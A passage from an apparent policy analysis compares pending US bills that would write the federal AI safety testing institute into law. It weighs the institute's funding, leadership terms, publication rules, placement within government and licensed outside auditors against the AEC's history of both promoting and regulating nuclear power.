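Congress could separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974 because a statute had assigned both jobs to the AEC. The American AI institute has no statute, so the main proposals in Washington would first give it one. Some would also secure its budget, move it out of NIST or have it license outside auditors. The AEC's history suggests two more safeguards, requiring the office to publish its own evaluations and giving its head a fixed term, but the main House texts contain neither.

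### The bills

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would change the least. The office would stay in NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep testing models by voluntary agreement. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) rules out any regulatory or enforcement power. The committee unanimously approved the bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

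The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte released on June 4 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is far more ambitious. It would put the office directly under the commerce secretary and have it license private auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire. For three years, it would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to drop that part. Transformer thought it had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

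The two sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than NIST's testers, would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

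In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26. It would write the institute into law and provide for prize competitions, public datasets and a review of federal rules that may be holding AI back, MeriTalk reports. A 2024 version cleared its committee but never became law. The House draft includes text from this bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

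| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | Under the commerce secretary, outside NIST |
| Promotional aim | Support activities that keep the US ahead in AI | Keep the US ahead and speed up secure innovation and adoption |
| Head | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term |
| Money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
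| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | The director publishes summaries of audit findings |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

### After the elections

None of the science committee's approved bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Lawmakers could also attach the bills to the annual defence bill, but the AI provisions they were pushing to add to it in November concerned chip sales to China, Lau and colleagues report.

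Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This removes much of the objection to the June draft, but it also makes the bill much less appealing to Republicans. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to overcome a veto by President Trump.

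The new majorities can question the institute without passing a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects them to ask how the institute's mission has changed since its two renamings, and whether turnover among its leaders and staff has hurt its independence.

The separation of nuclear regulation passed in 1974 because it was part of a popular energy bill. In 2026 legislators tied the AI institute to a dispute over state laws, which held it back. The institute's own provisions are uncontroversial enough to win a unanimous committee vote, so they would probably do better in a separate bill.

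### What a statute would protect

A statute would make the institute harder to abolish or redirect. LawAI, a legal research group, makes a related argument on behalf of the companies. It says the government has been relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company, and that Congress should fix this soon.

But a statute would also make the institute's promotional duty harder to remove. The duty in H.R. 9363 is weaker than the office's current one. An earlier text from the House Science Committee would have required the office to "ensure" American leadership in AI, while H.R. 9363 would require it only to "support activities" towards that end. Neither text includes Lutnick's instruction to resist burdensome foreign regulation among the office's main tasks.

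The Great American AI Act draft comes closer to the AEC's combination of jobs, because one office would both speed up the adoption of AI and license the people who judge whether it is safe. Under the draft's safety standard, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Any sensible regulator considers benefits, and critics of the NRC say it did so too little. But an office with a duty to spread AI has a reason to estimate those benefits generously, and estimates of rare disasters are so uncertain that a generous estimate of benefits can decide whether a model meets the standard.

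Under both texts, the commerce secretary appoints the director without Senate confirmation and can presumably dismiss the director too. A fixed term would make an early dismissal, like Collin Burns's after four days, look like the exception it should be, but it might do little more. The president dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC despite his five-year term and legal protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

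The office's budget for fiscal 2026 is at most $10 million, because Congress appropriated "up to" that amount. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, but appropriators would still decide each year how much to provide. According to Transformer, $20 million was the most that House rules allowed. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

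The June draft offers stronger protection by letting the office charge fees to auditors and large developers and keep the money in its own Treasury account, without waiting for Congress. That would make it harder for a department to underfund the testers. The office would set the fees by rule, so a company could not cut its payment after a bad report, which would limit the risk of capture by the industry.

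H.R. 9363 lets the director publish evaluations but doesn't require it, so the June 2026 halt in publication would have been legal under the bill. The bill also forbids the office to release information a company has supplied unless the company agrees. Companies need a promise like this before they will hand over trade secrets. But the rule would not protect Chinese models that anyone can download, so the bill would write the present imbalance in disclosure into law.

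The June draft has a better rule for companies. A developer that leaves something out of its public safety report must describe what kind of material it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. Congress could require the same of the institute. The institute could still keep details about hacking secret, but outsiders would know that a finding existed, as they did with the ACRS's advice after 1957. The draft would also let state attorneys general receive audit reports, so some readers would be outside the president's control.

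### Where to put the institute

H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the office out of NIST, and only to another part of the Commerce Department. Such a move could raise the office's rank, since an office that reports directly to the secretary is harder to bypass than one inside a measurement laboratory. But the office would still be in a department whose job is economic growth.

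The Department of Energy has the best technical case of the three departments that members of the science committee have considered. It runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, according to Transformer. Those laboratories have the expertise needed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

The Energy Department also runs the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The department needs powerful models for this, so if the AI testers moved there, it would be testing its own suppliers' models. It already both promotes and oversees its new test reactors. The move would put the testers in the agency that inherited the AEC's development work.

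Leaving them at NIST doesn't avoid the Genesis Mission entirely. In August NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the mission, though two other centers, for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, would do the work. The conflict between promotion and oversight would be worse at the Energy Department, which is responsible for the whole mission.

The War Department buys a lot of AI and has been in a legal fight with Anthropic, so it would be a poor judge of that company's models. The State Department has less at stake but fewer people who can test a model.

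Another bill would leave the institute as it is and give the most sensitive testing to an intelligence agency. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway.

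The National Security Agency has no duty to help AI companies sell anything, so its role is separate from promotion. But because the agency breaks into foreign computer systems, it has its own reason to keep quiet about a model that is good at hacking.

### Licensed auditors and a clearinghouse

Outside auditors could reduce the harm from an institute that promotes AI, because a second group would see the same models. Under the June draft, a large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and give it unredacted records. The auditor would report directly to the government and have seven days to report new information that overturned an earlier favourable finding. The government could revoke the auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But the developer would choose the auditor and could ignore its recommendations.

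Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model, argues that auditors competing for work will improve their methods faster than any law could. That is plausible for methods, but developers are the customers, and they may prefer an auditor who finds less. To prevent this, Fathom relies on the threat that auditors will lose their licences, which works best when bad audits soon lead to visible failures. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax auditor might look as good as a strict one for years, much as the AEC's reactors looked safe. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a disaster is imminent.

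Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, propose a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers could not choose their own. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and pay for the system with fees from the industry. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this arrangement with the audits of public companies, which accredited firms carry out under an independent board.

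Neutral assignment is the most valuable part of their plan, because auditors have less reason to please a client that can't replace them. The fees are the weak point because participation would be voluntary. A developer that disliked a strict report could stop paying, unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit or Congress made the fees compulsory. The White House and the companies would also have to stay out of the clearinghouse's appointments. If the commerce secretary chose its head, it would have the same weakness as the institute.

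### The British proposals

The Commons business committee's plan for a British law would create a regulator separate from the institute, which divides the work more clearly than the June draft does. It would also give the institute a legal right of access to models. That right would protect the institute's judgement as well as its access, because a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its reports.

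Peter Kyle's 2024 plan for an arm's-length body addressed a different weakness: ministers who want AI in public services are also in charge of the testers. The case against the plan is that the institute already has influence without legal powers. Transformer credits the institute with feeding into existing regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Some of that influence probably comes from being close to the prime minister, so a more distant body could lose it. Burnham has so far chosen to keep the institute close and the rules voluntary.

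### What separation could cost

Companies let the American institute test their models partly because it can't punish them. H.R. 9363 protects this arrangement by forbidding any government to use what a company tells the testers to regulate that company. If the same office issued licences, companies might volunteer less. That would matter less if the law compelled them to cooperate, as nuclear law compels utilities. The worst arrangement would be a separate body that companies distrusted as a regulator but that couldn't require anything of them.

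Separating the two jobs could also divide a small pool of experts. H.R. 9363 would let the office hire only 15 technical experts on special pay, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the cap. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's own. Carrigan found that keeping two jobs together can be better when both need the same people and information. That applies well to testing a model for dangers and writing security standards for it, but less well to finding ways to get more hospitals to buy AI.

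If Congress passed every proposal, a developer might deal with NIST's testers, an under secretary in the Commerce Department, a licensed auditor and the National Security Agency about the same model. Some overlap is useful, because one group can catch what another misses or is told not to mention. But all four would need experts from the same small pool.

A small independent body would also have few allies. Utilities could not operate reactors without a licence from the NRC, but companies could easily ignore an AI body with $20 million and no powers, and a hostile administration could easily close it. It would need supporters in Congress, and some may come from a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on December 1, had backed a joint committee on AI.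 Such a committee could defend the institute's budget, but the joint committee that oversaw the AEC also pressed for faster licences.
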